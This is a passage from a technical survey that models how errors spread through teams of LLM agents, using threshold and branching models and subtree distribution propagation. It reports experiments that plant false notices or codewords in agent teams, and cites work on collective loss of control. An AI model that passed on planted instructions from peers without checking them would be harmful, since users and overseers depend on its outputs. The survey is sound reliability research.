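| Migration must be limited | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.02 | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Police should be defunded | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
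| Right to own a gun | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The results of the full simulations were close to the predictions. On the networks with mean degree 5, the four posts tipped at seed shares between 5.9% and 20.6%, against a predicted range of 5.8% to 21.1%. On the networks with hubs, they tipped between 5.6% and 14.7%, about one percentage point higher than predicted. The relative gap was largest for the gun post on the sparse network, where it tipped at about 3% instead of the predicted 1.6%. Baumann and Starnini attribute the deviations near tipping points to the finite size of the networks. The police post also spread slightly earlier than predicted from its measured response.

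The cascade condition explains why the gun post is so different on the sparse network. An edge there leads to a two-neighbour agent with probability 0.27 and to a three-neighbour agent with probability 0.27. A newly failed agent always tips a two-neighbour agent, which can pass the post to one other neighbour. It tips a three-neighbour agent with probability 0.82, and that agent can pass the post to two others. Together they contribute 0.27 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 × 0.82, or about 0.71, to the total. Agents with more neighbours raise the total to 0.79, compared with at most 0.33 for the other posts. The total is still below 1, so a vanishingly small seed dies out, but the equation predicts that 16 seeds among 1,000 agents are enough to make failures jump to 73% of the network.

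The agreement is partly built into the design, because the agents see only *m*, *k* and the post, and the experimenters measured the response to exactly those things. The measured *f* therefore determines the entire distribution of cascade sizes in this setting, since one can replace each query with a random draw. But the published comparison covers only average sizes. Near a tipping point, the standard error of the average over 100 runs reached 4 percentage points, so single runs had a standard deviation of about 40 points, with some growing into large cascades and others stopping early.

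Real agents will also differ from those in the experiment, which used one small model, one prompt and four political posts, on artificial networks with few short loops. The instruction to maximise engagement probably makes these agents more likely to share than an agent that has to get a calculation right. Working agents also read their neighbours' arguments, whereas these agents saw only a count.

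### Why an average response misleads

Measuring a single response curve, as a function of the fraction *m*/*k*, and using it for every agent takes fewer measurements than measuring a separate response for every degree. Baumann and Starnini tested this shortcut by averaging their own measurements over all the degrees that occur in a network. On the networks with hubs, the averaged response predicted that every post would take off from a seed of 1% or less, whereas the separate responses for each degree required 4–13%. Only 11% of the agents in those networks have ten or more neighbours, but they cover so many different degrees that they make up 94% of the average. The averaged response therefore gave ordinary agents, with three to five neighbours, nearly the same response as a hub.

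On the sparse network, the error for the gun post was in the opposite direction. With a third of the neighbours sharing, the average gave a probability of 0.45 instead of the measured 0.82, and the predicted cascade never took off. Weighting each degree by its number of agents reduced the error on average but did not remove it. A response measured in one large group was even less accurate. Cascades took off in every network from a seed of 0.5% when the researchers applied this response by the fraction of neighbours sharing, but the post hardly spread beyond its seeds when they applied it by the number.

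There is no simple correction factor either. To a first approximation, the error in the final size is

Σ *W*(*m*, *k*) × (true response − assumed response),

where the sum runs over all *m* and *k*. The weight *W* is large for the combinations that the cascade meets often. It also contains the factor 1/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the number of further failures that one extra failure causes on average. If *g* is 0.9, the cascade magnifies a mistake in the response tenfold. Two posts whose responses depend on degree to the same extent can still produce errors that differ by a factor of about two, because they deviate at different values of *m* and *k*. An operator with a limited budget should therefore measure most carefully the situations that a cascade would actually pass through. In a network with hubs, these include the hubs' own responses.

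### Errors in working teams

In a working team, an agent receives an error inside a plan or a piece of code, without a count of how many colleagues support it. Xie and colleagues planted a notice in teams of only three or four agents, and it reached every agent in five of six frameworks. In the sixth, a chain of four agents, an average of 89.2% failed, with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points. Few published results include a figure like this standard deviation, which shows how much cascade sizes vary in agent teams.

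Their low infection rates for errors that start in an outer agent, 9.7% and 15.9%, also need careful interpretation. If those figures are shares of four agents at the end of a run, one failed agent counts as 25%. An average of 9.7% would then mean that no agent failed in at least 61% of runs, including the one that received the notice. The rate may therefore be low as much because the outer agent ignored the notice, or was never called on, as because the central agent stopped the error from spreading. A tail estimate has to separate these explanations, because the first affects how often cascades start and the second affects how far they spread.

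To measure transmission itself, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials per network. They then fitted two numbers. The first, *β*, is the probability that a failed neighbour passes on the codeword in one round, and the second, *δ*, is the probability that a failed agent drops it again. If *s*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* has failed, their model is

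*s*ᵢ(new) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ) × [1 − Π(1 − *βs*ⱼ)],

where the product runs over the agents *j* whose output agent *i* reads. It resembles the independent cascade model, except that a failed neighbour tries again in every round.

| Network of five agents | *β* | *δ* | Share failed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star with a central agent | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
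| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

*β* is highest in the chain, where an agent reads at most one other, and lowest where each agent reads four. If a single probability per edge described these agents, *β* would be about the same in every row. The trials are few and the model is crude, but the pattern agrees with the finding that an agent's response to one neighbour depends on how many neighbours it has. These rates also come from agents copying a codeword. An agent can repeat a meaningless string without believing anything false, so the rates may not carry over to wrong claims.

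Under the study's early-warning rule, errors should grow if *β* times the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix exceeds *δ*. The one-way chain shows the rule's weakness in small teams. Nothing can circulate in the chain, so its largest eigenvalue is zero and the rule predicts no growth. Yet 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword, because one pass along the chain is enough to spread it. Xie and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

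### Errors that later agents correct

Errors that arise naturally can behave very differently from planted ones. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for lack of factual support, using reference facts and a language model as judge. Their design also includes planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but the reported results cover natural errors in chains of two and three.

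The average score fell from 0.41 to 0.35 in the chains of two and from 0.42 to 0.27 in the chains of three. Part of the fall probably comes from the order of the models. GPT-5.3 apparently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so a change of position was also a change of model. The evidence for this order is that LLaMA's average score over all its answers equals the final score of the three-agent chains to six decimal places, and the other averages fit the same pattern. A separate test with six different orders suggests that some of the correction is real, since GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 and 0.34 in the two orders where it came last, compared with 0.42 when it came first.

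The results for single claims are more useful for a cascade model. At the first handover, the next agent corrected 32% of the claims, left 25% as false as before and made 9% worse. At the second, it corrected 39%, left 18% as false as before and made 6% worse. The rest became weaker, disappeared or changed in other ways. These percentages are rough because they include some claims that were true, but they suggest that a false claim remains at least as false after a handover about a third of the time or less. At that rate, an agent's output would have to reach about three others for the number of errors to grow. Multiplying the rates for the two handovers gives an 8% chance that a false claim survives both, which is probably too low because a claim that has already fooled one agent is likely to be plausible.

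Xie and colleagues found almost complete spread, which seems to conflict with the other experiment, but the agents faced different tasks in the two. A model's training data includes a great deal about photosynthesis, so it can detect a mistake about it. It has no independent information about where a company keeps its data, and the planted notice had the authority of an instruction. The scores on individual topics fit this explanation only in part. They were lowest for photosynthesis and DNA, at 0.27, and highest for black holes and the Roman Empire, at 0.49 and 0.47, although the training data surely covers all four extensively. The refund team's error about dollars and cents resembles the planted notice much more than a textbook mistake.

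Correction also lowered factual accuracy in the chains of three, from 0.789 to 0.769, because later agents removed or distorted some true claims along with the false ones.

### Adding up local responses

Mistral's decisions about posts could be combined into a prediction for a whole network. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried the equivalent for teams of agents that answer questions. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error planted in the input. A language model then scored how much each agent's input and output had changed, from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error. From these scores they fitted two maps for each agent, one describing how changes in its sources combine into a change in its input, and the other how that change affects its output. Their method, REPA, chains the maps along the workflow and treats each round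 of feedback as a new set of agents.

Suppose a false document changes a worker's input by 0.8, and every agent passes on half of the change it receives. The worker's answer changes by 0.4, and the answer of a reviewer that reads that answer changes by 0.2. If a second worker reads the same document and the reviewer reads both workers' answers, the reviewer receives a total change of 0.8, and its own answer changes by 0.4.

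The researchers tested REPA on six workflows and three Qwen models with between 9 and 122 billion parameters. REPA ranked the test conditions by how much it predicted the final answer would change, and the rank correlation with the measured order was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A direct fit from the planted error to the final answer, which ignores the agents in between, reached 0.36 to 0.58. This is good evidence that local measurements carry information about the whole team. REPA predicted the size of the change only slightly better than the direct fit, with an average error of about 0.23 instead of 0.25. On ErrPropBench-10, the group's benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. The method can therefore help an operator decide which of two designs is more fragile, but it is less reliable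 for estimating how fragile each one is.

Yu and colleagues state that their scores are not probabilities of failure. A linear method like theirs could not easily supply a tail probability, because it adds up average effects and does not track whether agents err together. Joint errors are a concern because, in the same study, an error planted in one agent's input lowered the accuracy of the final answer by about 2–4 percentage points on average, while the same error in an input shared by several agents lowered it by 16–27 points.

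### Teams that mix models

Each of these response functions describes a single model, but a team may combine several models. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models in pairs on judging sentiment, detecting sarcasm and answering common-sense questions. Both agents first answered alone. When they disagreed, one agent, the listener, saw the answer and explanation of the other, the speaker, and answered again. The researchers repeated every step ten times per text and measured how far the listener's probabilities moved towards the speaker's answer, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete switch. This is roughly an agent's response when its only neighbour has failed, although the speaker was sometimes right.

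Most pairs scored above 0.5. The scores varied more between listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than between speakers (0.10). Message passing already allows each agent its own response function, and if the speaker matters little, seven language models need about seven measurements instead of 49. This is only an approximation, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17–79% less open to influence from other models than from a copy of itself, while Meta's Llama 70B was 13–27% more open. Mixing models can therefore make a team safer or less safe.

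Larger models were not systematically harder to persuade than smaller ones of the same family, and models that answered confidently could still be easy to persuade. On the sarcasm task, Google's Gemma 27B gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for 99.95% of the texts, yet its susceptibility was 0.89, among the highest in the study. An operator who picks a reviewer because it always gives the same verdict could end up with one that changes its verdict as soon as another agent disagrees.

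The listening agent became more certain of its original answer after hearing the opposite answer in 7–15% of cases, depending on the task. Threshold models cannot represent this, because in them a failed neighbour can only make failure more likely. The effect would usually slow a cascade, but it could also stop an agent that is already wrong from accepting a neighbour's correct answer.

### What an estimate of the tail needs

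The first requirement is the probability that a cascade starts, which *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates from the probability that it spreads. If each of *M* roughly independent sessions goes wrong by itself with probability *p*, at least one goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ. For *p* = 0.001 and 1,000 sessions, that is 63%. For spread, the paper uses the same kind of average as the cascade condition. This average can mislead because a few agents may have much more influence than the rest. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that a few widely read agents did most of the spreading.

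The experiments supply some of the necessary quantities and leave others almost untouched:

| Quantity | What the experiments supply |
|---|---|
| How often each agent errs without influence from others | Very little, because most experimenters plant the error; Jamshidi and colleagues score natural errors but do not count how often a task contains one |
| Chance of failing, for each number of failed neighbours | Baumann and Starnini, for one small model sharing posts; Laustsen and colleagues, for a single neighbour |
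| Who reads whose output | Known from the design of the team or from its message logs |
| Whether agents fail independently | Only the indirect sign from Yu and colleagues that shared inputs do far more damage |
| How often a failed agent recovers | Xie and colleagues, for a codeword over five rounds; Jamshidi and colleagues, for claims passed along short chains |

An injection experiment doesn't measure how often errors arise without being planted. If a planted error reaches every agent in every run, the probability of a total failure in normal use equals the probability that such an error arises, which could be one job in ten or one in a million.

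Estimates of how agents respond must also be precise. In the version of the refund team where the first worker always starts with the wrong claim and the others follow the planner, the probability of total failure equals the planner's chance of accepting the claim. If that chance is 1%, 200 queries will include no acceptances about 13% of the time, and the estimated probability of total failure will then be zero.

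## Why cascade sizes vary so widely

The same error, starting in the same agent, can stop after one step on one occasion and reach the whole team on another. Part of this variation comes from the shape of the network and the rest from chance. Chance alone can produce cascades of very different sizes, even if all agents are alike.

### Chance without any structure

In a branching process, one agent fails and causes a random number of further failures, with mean *m*. Each newly failed agent does the same, independently of the others, until no new failures occur. The mean *m* is the left-hand side of the cascade condition. The model never runs out of agents, so it describes a cascade that is still small compared with its network.

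Suppose the number of failures each agent causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, as it does in the simplest random network under the independent cascade model, where *m* = *zp*. If *n* agents fail in total, they together cause exactly *n* − 1 failures, because no other agent caused the seed's failure. The sum of *n* independent Poisson numbers is also Poisson, with mean *mn*, so it equals *n* − 1 with probability e⁻ᵐⁿ(*mn*)ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!.

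Some of these outcomes don't produce a cascade of *n* agents, however. For *n* = 2, the first agent must cause one failure and the second none. In the opposite order, the cascade stops at the seed. More generally, if we write the *n* numbers in a list and rotate it, exactly one of the *n* rotations keeps the cascade going until the last agent. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) applies the general theorem behind this argument to failure cascades. Dividing by *n* gives the Borel distribution of the total size *S*:

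P(*S* = *n*) = e⁻ᵐⁿ (*mn*)ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*!

The same formula gives the size of the cluster around a given node in a large, sparse random network, according to *Susceptibility in subcritical random graphs* (2008). If we decide in advance which edges will transmit and delete the others, a cascade from that node is the cluster around it in the remaining network.

The formula becomes easier to read for large *n*. Stirling's approximation replaces *n*! with √(2π*n*) × (*n*/e)ⁿ, and most of the factors then cancel:

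P(*S* = *n*) ≈ *n*^(−3/2) × exp(−*n*/*n*(cut)) / (*m*√(2π)), where *n*(cut) = 1/(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

Well below the cut-off *n*(cut), the probability falls slowly, as a power of *n*. Beyond it, the exponential factor takes over and larger cascades quickly become very rare. The average size is 1/(1 − *m*) and the variance is *m*/(1 − *m*)³, which gives:

| *m* | Average size | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Chance that only the seed fails | Chance of 100 or more failures |
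|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 61% | below 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 187 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | about 20,000 | 37% | 7.1% |

At *m* = 0.9, more than half of all cascades stop at one or two agents, although the average size is ten. Raising *m* from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the average by five and the chance of 100 or more failures by about a billion. A small error in measuring *m* can therefore change the estimated chance of a very large cascade far more than it changes the estimated average.

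At *m* = 1 the cut-off disappears and the average cascade size becomes infinite. The chance of at least *n* failures is then about 0.8/√*n*, so reaching a size a hundred times as large is only ten times less likely. The exponent 3/2 comes from two factors. The rotation argument gives the first, 1/*n*. The second is the chance that a sum of *n* random numbers equals one exact value near its average, which is proportional to 1/√*n* because the sum varies by about √*n*. Both steps require only a finite variance, not a Poisson distribution, so the same exponent appears in many different systems.

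*Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes* (2019), a study of earthquakes, describes an exponent of 3/2 as common in models of avalanches without loops. It also reports that at *m* = 0.99, the Borel distribution could not be distinguished from a pure power law within the range of sizes observed. Cascade sizes that appear to follow a power law are therefore poor evidence that *m* is exactly 1.

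### What a finite network adds

If *m* is greater than 1, a branching process may never stop. A cascade in a real network has to stop because the number of agents is limited, and cascade sizes then fall into two groups, small and large. For example, in the independent cascade model on the simplest random network, with 1,000 agents, *m* = 1.5 and a single seed, the cascade dies out early with probability 42%, after an average of fewer than three failures. Otherwise it reaches about 583 agents, give or take 42. The average over all runs is about 340, but cascades close to that size almost never occur.

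The Borel formula doesn't account for the large cascades because it assumes an infinite network. In the simulations in *Self-organized model of cascade spreading*, the distribution of cascade sizes has a second maximum at a large size when failures spread easily, which the branching calculation also doesn't predict.

Under the independent cascade model, large cascades in such a network become smaller as they become rarer. At *m* = 1.1, about 18% of seeds start a large cascade, and each of these cascades reaches about 18% of the agents. Threshold models can behave differently, as Watts found by comparing the two ends of the range in which global cascades occur.

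He simulated 1,000 agents at a mean degree of 1.05, near the lower edge, and at 6.14, near the upper one. At the lower edge, cascade sizes followed a power law with an exponent he could not distinguish from 3/2. At the upper edge, the distribution of sizes had two separate peaks. Almost all cascades were tiny, and large ones seemed exponentially unlikely, but in one of the 1,000 trials the cascade spread through the entire system.

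If the threshold is 0.18, as in his other simulations, one early failure causes about 1.03 further failures on average at the lower edge and 0.85 at the upper edge. The networks differ once a cascade has grown, although a branching process with these values would make them look fairly similar. In the sparse network at the lower edge, nearly every agent fails as soon as one neighbour does, and a cascade stops only where the connections run out. Its size therefore depends on the sizes of the network's fragments, which follow the 3/2 law near the point where the fragments join up.

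In the dense network, few agents are vulnerable, so a cascade usually stops at once. If it continues, the other agents acquire several failed neighbours, and each failure causes more failures than before. The mean *m* doesn't capture this acceleration because it describes only the first steps. Watts also found that global cascades become rarer but larger towards the upper edge, the reverse of the pattern in the independent cascade model.

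### When every agent reads every other

*Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks* (Burkholz, Herrmann and Schweitzer, 2018) derives closed formulas for the full distribution of cascade sizes in two extreme kinds of network. One is the complete network, in which every agent is a neighbour of every other. The other is the star, in which one central agent is the only neighbour of all the others.

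In a complete network of *N* agents, write *F*ⱼ for the probability that an agent fails if *j* others have failed, so that *F*₀ is the chance that it is a seed. Exactly *k* agents fail if some group of *k* brings itself down and the remaining *N* − *k* agents all withstand *k* failures:

P(*C* = *k*) = (*N* choose *k*) × *a*ₖ × (1 − *F*ₖ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

Here *a*ₖ is the probability that all members of a given group of *k* fail without help from outside it. It starts from *a*₀ = 1 and follows from the values for smaller groups:

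*a*ₖ = Σⱼ (−1)ᵏ⁺ʲ⁺¹ (*k* choose *j*) (*F*ⱼ)ᵏ⁻ʲ *a*ⱼ, with *j* running from 0 to *k* − 1.

For two agents this gives *a*₂ = 2*F*₀*F*₁ − *F*₀². Both fail if each would fail after one failure, unless neither is a seed, because then each would need the other to fail first. The alternating signs in the formula remove such cases for larger groups.

Suppose five agents all read one another, each is a seed with probability 0.1, and the thresholds of the others lie evenly between 0 and 1. Then *F*ⱼ = 0.1 + 0.9 × *j*/4, and the formula gives:

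| Agents failed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 59.0% | 10.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 22.5% |

The average cascade size is 1.4 agents, but the second most likely outcome is that all five agents fail. A cascade never stops at exactly four, because an agent whose four neighbours have all failed is certain to fail too.

Burkholz and colleagues studied larger networks with thresholds drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5. An agent whose threshold falls below zero is a seed. With 50 agents, the distribution of cascade sizes had a single symmetric peak only if thresholds varied widely. As thresholds became more alike, the distribution of cascade sizes grew broader and then split into two peaks. Cascade sizes may therefore be harder to predict in a team of near-identical agents than in a varied one.

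The formula is impractical for very large networks because it multiplies huge numbers by tiny ones, so they simulated 10,000 cascades at each network size instead. When the agents' thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.4, the two peaks in cascade size persisted in networks of ten million agents, whereas exactly half of the agents would fail in an infinite network with the same thresholds. They conclude that approximations for infinite networks are unreliable for practically all real systems.

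That conclusion is too broad, because a standard deviation of 0.4 is almost exactly the critical value. When half of the agents have failed, one more failure causes another 0.997 on average, and it would cause 1 at a standard deviation of 0.399. An approximate calculation places the two peaks near 27% and 73% for 1,000 agents, but near 47% and 53% for ten million, where the difference hardly matters. With a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly all cascades among ten million agents would end within 0.25 percentage points of 50%, while cascade sizes in a team of 1,000 would still vary by about 8 points in either direction. The warning is therefore most relevant to systems near a critical point and to small teams, which include today's agent teams.

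### Hubs and orchestrators

The second peak in a star has a different cause, which does not weaken as the network grows. If the central agent keeps working, the only outer agents that fail are those that fail on their own, but if it fails, it exposes all the others to failure at once.

Let *f* be the probability that an outer agent fails by itself, and *g* the probability that it fails if the centre has failed. While the centre works, the number of failures is binomial. The first part of the formula in Burkholz and colleagues is therefore

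(*N* − 1 choose *k*) × *f*ᵏ × (1 − *f*)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ᵏ × P(centre withstands *k* failures).

The second part covers the runs in which the centre fails. It sums over the possible numbers of outer agents that failed before the centre did, because that number determines the centre's risk of failing.

In a very large star, nearly all random variation among the outer agents averages out, so the cascade's size depends almost entirely on whether the centre fails. If the thresholds are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, the cascade includes 4.8% of the agents with probability 93.4%, and 95.2% of them with probability 6.6%. The average is 10.7%, but no single cascade comes close to that size. Adding more outer agents narrows both peaks in the distribution of cascade sizes but does not move them closer together.

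A large hub does not always create a second peak. Burkholz and colleagues also considered a rule from finance in which a failing node divides a fixed amount of damage equally among its neighbours. Under this rule, the central node of a star fails in most runs, but each outer node receives so little damage that few of them fail, and the distribution of cascade sizes has a single peak. Under a third rule, from the study of breaking fibres, a failed node passes its whole load to the survivors. On a complete network, the load on the remaining nodes doubles once half have failed, so large cascades usually end in total collapse. Agents that take over the tasks of failed agents might behave like these fibres.

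Many agent teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and collects the results, so their communication graph is roughly a star. Suppose an orchestrator directs 20 workers and fails in 10% of runs. Each worker has a 5% chance of failing on its own, but a 90% chance if the orchestrator fails. The average is 2.8 failed agents per run, but a typical run has about one failure if the orchestrator works and about 19, including the orchestrator, if it fails. Fewer than one run in 1,000 ends with between 6 and 14 failures.

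The chance of 15 or more failures is almost exactly 10%, the orchestrator's own failure rate. Reducing the workers' error rate from 5% to 1% lowers the average number of failures to 2.1 but doesn't change this chance, unless the orchestrator's errors come from the workers. Halving the orchestrator's failure rate halves the chance. An operator concerned about large cascades should therefore usually check what the orchestrator accepts before improving the workers.

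In the star-shaped teams of agents that Xie and colleagues tested, errors spread much further from the central agent than from an outer one. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

An orchestrator may also notice a problem without stopping it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the causes of 95 failed runs, some of them by Magentic-One, a team of agents whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of progress. The team detected an error in 41% of its failed runs, mainly because the ledger flagged repetition, but did not respond effectively. Evidence against the error was present but unused in 90% of these runs. The sample contains only failures, so it does not measure how often an orchestrator stops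 an error.

The distribution of cascade sizes can have several peaks when a network has several hubs. *Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions* (Burkholz, 2019) compared exact results for a tree against a million simulated cascades. According to the preprint, *Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions on finite trees* (Burkholz, 2018), the tree has 181 nodes, including hubs with 69 and 50 neighbours, and the thresholds are normally distributed with mean and standard deviation 0.5. The peaks roughly match the cases in which no hub, one hub or both hubs fail.

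Cascade sizes vary widely because an agent with only one neighbour is much more likely to fail if that neighbour fails. In this tree, its probability of failure is 16% if the neighbour works and 84% if the neighbour fails. If most of each hub's neighbours have no other neighbours, the larger hub adds about 47 failures when it fails and the smaller one about 34. Long paths make the peaks in the distribution of sizes less distinct, because a failure can stop at any point along them and produce many intermediate sizes.

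Burkholz found only one peak on the same tree under the independent cascade model, with the seed and transmission probabilities both set to 0.2. The larger hub has so many chances to fail that it fails in at least 95% of runs. Its failure raises the risk of an agent with no other neighbour only from 20% to 36%. A hub therefore creates a clear extra peak if it fails in some runs but not others and its failure greatly raises the risk of many other agents.

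These peaks don't require finely tuned parameters. Burkholz chose parameters away from any critical point, and Burkholz and Quackenbush found distributions with several peaks on trees of 100,000 and a million nodes. They also calculated how likely each node is to have failed, given the size of the cascade. The failure of a large hub usually separates small cascades from larger ones, but the very largest also require the failure of nodes that a cascade seldom reaches. Protecting the orchestrator may therefore prevent most large cascades, but the risk of a complete failure also depends on agents at the edge of the network.

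### An exact result from the physics of magnets

Physicists had worked out exact cascade sizes for a threshold model on trees long before these studies. In *Distribution of Avalanche Sizes in the Hysteretic Response*, Sabhapandit, Shukla and Dhar (2000) studied the random-field Ising model, which describes a magnet as many spins, each pointing up or down. Three things act on each spin: its neighbours, an external field and its own fixed random field. If all spins start down and the external field slowly rises, a spin flips up once enough of its neighbours have flipped, so it behaves like an agent with a random threshold. A group of spins that flip together is a cascade, which physicists call an avalanche.

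*Hysteresis in magnets* (2025) explains that a magnetisation curve averaged over many samples can look smooth, even though any single sample moves in jumps of different sizes. To find the distribution of jump sizes, Sabhapandit and colleagues used an infinite tree in which every spin has *k* neighbours. They first calculated the probability *q* that a spin has flipped while its parent, the next spin towards the root, is still down. This probability is the same quantity as the message used to calculate the expected size.

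They then defined *Q*ₙ as the probability that a spin is still down, and that flipping its parent would make exactly *n* spins flip in the branch that starts with this spin. Sizes in separate branches are independent and have to be added, which is easiest with the series *Q*(*x*) = Σₙ *Q*ₙ*x*ⁿ, because multiplying two such series adds the sizes they describe. In the notation used for agents, their equation is

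*Q*(*x*) = *Q*₀ + *x* Σₘ (*k* − 1 choose *m*) *q*ᵐ [*F*(*m* + 1, *k*) − *F*(*m*, *k*)] *Q*(*x*)ᵏ⁻¹⁻ᵐ.

The factor *x* counts the spin itself, *m* is the number of its other neighbours that have already flipped, and the term in square brackets is the probability that the parent's flip is the one that makes the spin flip. Each of the remaining *k* − 1 − *m* neighbours then starts a new branch. An ordinary branching process would leave out the spins that have already flipped, even though they make their neighbours easier to flip.

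For three neighbours and evenly spread random fields, the equation can be solved explicitly. Over the middle range of the external field, the probability of an avalanche of size *s* falls as *s*^(−3/2) times an exponential factor with a cut-off of at most about eight spins. With four or more neighbours and random fields that follow a narrow bell-shaped curve, the magnetisation jumps at one value of the external field. As the field approaches that value, the cut-off grows without limit, leaving a pure *s*^(−3/2) power law. Large avalanches can therefore serve as a warning of the jump in this model, whereas small cascades gave almost no warning at the upper edge in Watts's simulations.

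Counting all avalanches as the field rises over its whole range gives an exponent of 5/2 instead, because avalanches of size *s* are common only when the field is within about 1/*s* of the jump, which contributes another factor of 1/*s*. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) and *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) fitted exponents between 2 and 3 to cascades among AI agents. Records from agent teams also mix easy and difficult conditions, so these exponents don't rule out a simple branching mechanism.

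Sabhapandit and colleagues could reduce the problem to one equation because all the spins in their infinite tree have the same number of neighbours and the same distribution of random fields. In a finite team with an orchestrator, a few reviewers and many workers, the branches differ in size and probabilities, so each needs its own distribution.

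## The exact distribution of cascade sizes on a tree

Subtree distribution propagation (SDP) computes the probability of every possible cascade size in a finite tree, even if no two agents are alike. It visits each agent once and combines the size distributions of the branches below that agent. Burkholz introduced the method for threshold models and similar response functions. Burkholz and Quackenbush later gave a faster version for the independent cascade model, in which every agent can have its own seed probability and every channel its own transmission probability.

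### Why each agent's own probability is not enough

Belief propagation gives the exact probability that each agent in a tree fails. In the refund team without its reviewer, the planner fails with probability 0.19 and each of the three workers with probability 0.244. These four probabilities sum to 0.922, which is the expected cascade size, but they don't determine the chance that all four agents fail. If the agents failed independently, that chance would be 0.19 × 0.244³, or 0.28%. It is actually 19%, because the workers always accept a wrong claim from the planner, so the whole team fails whenever the planner does.

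*N* agents can end up in 2ᴺ different combinations of working and failed, so a complete record of which failures coincide would be far too long. The distribution of the cascade size, however, has only *N* + 1 entries. SDP stays manageable because it tracks only the number of failures in each branch, not which agents failed.

### From the leaves to the root

The calculation starts from a root, which can be any agent without affecting the result. Every other agent then has one parent, its neighbour on the path to the root, and its remaining neighbours are its children. An agent without children is a leaf. An agent's branch is the agent and everything below it.

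Starting from the leaves, the program passes a message from each agent to its parent. The message is a list of probabilities for the number of failures in the agent's branch and is unrelated to the text that the AI agents exchange.

The number of failures in a branch depends on whether the parent fails, because a failed parent can pass the error down. A worker therefore sends its coordinator separate messages for the cases where the coordinator fails and where it does not. Within each case, the branches under the coordinator are independent, because the only path between them in a tree runs through the coordinator.

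Independent counts are easy to add. If one branch has *b* failures with probability *X*(*b*), and another has *b* failures with probability *Y*(*b*), together they have *a* failures with probability

(*X* ∗ *Y*)(*a*) = Σ_b *X*(*b*) *Y*(*a* − *b*).

This operation, a convolution, sums over every way of splitting *a* failures between the two branches. Repeating it adds further branches one at a time.

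The remaining difficulty is the order of failures, since a worker may have made the coordinator fail or the other way round. A program that allowed both at once could count two agents as bringing each other down, although neither had any reason to fail first. SDP avoids this by checking whether an agent would fail even if its parent had not. Only then can its failure be a cause of the parent's. The final cascade size depends on which failure could have caused the other, not on when each happened.

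### The equations for the independent cascade model

Let agent *n* be a seed with probability *ρ*. If *n* fails, it makes its parent fail with probability *w*↑, and if the parent fails, the parent makes *n* fail with probability *w*↓. For a one-way channel, either *w*↑ or *w*↓ is zero. All three probabilities can differ from agent to agent.

Each agent computes three lists. In each of them, *a* is the number of failures below *n*, not counting *n* itself:

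- *W*(*a*) covers the case in which *n* keeps working, because it is not a seed, no child makes it fail, and neither does its parent;
- *L*(*a*) covers the case in which *n* would have kept working, but its parent makes it fail;
- *E*(*a*) covers the case in which *n* fails without its parent's help, either as a seed or because of a child.

Burkholz and Quackenbush write these lists as *p*_na, *p*_la and *p*_a. The probability that the parent's attempt succeeds or fails enters only in the messages, not in *W* and *L*.

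The agent then sends three messages to its parent. In these, *a* counts *n* as well:

*B*(*a*) = *W*(*a*) + (1 − *w*↑) *E*(*a* − 1)

*A*⁰(*a*) = (1 − *w*↓) *W*(*a*) + *w*↓ *L*(*a* − 1) + (1 − *w*↑) *E*(*a* − 1)

*A*(*a*) = *A*⁰(*a*) + *w*↑ *E*(*a* − 1)

Message *B* applies when the parent has not failed. The branch may contain failures, and *n* itself may have failed, but *n* has not passed its failure to the parent. Message *A*⁰ applies when the parent has failed for some reason other than *n*. Its three terms cover the cases in which *n* survives the parent's failure, fails because of it, or had failed anyway without passing its failure to the parent. Message *A* adds the case in which *n* did pass its failure to the parent, so it covers every way the parent can have failed.

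If *n* has children numbered 1, 2 and so on, it obtains its own lists from their messages:

*W* = (1 − *ρ*) × (*B*₁ ∗ *B*₂ ∗ …)

*L* = (1 − *ρ*) × (*A*⁰₁ ∗ *A*⁰₂ ∗ …)

*E* = (*A*₁ ∗ *A*₂ ∗ …) − *L*

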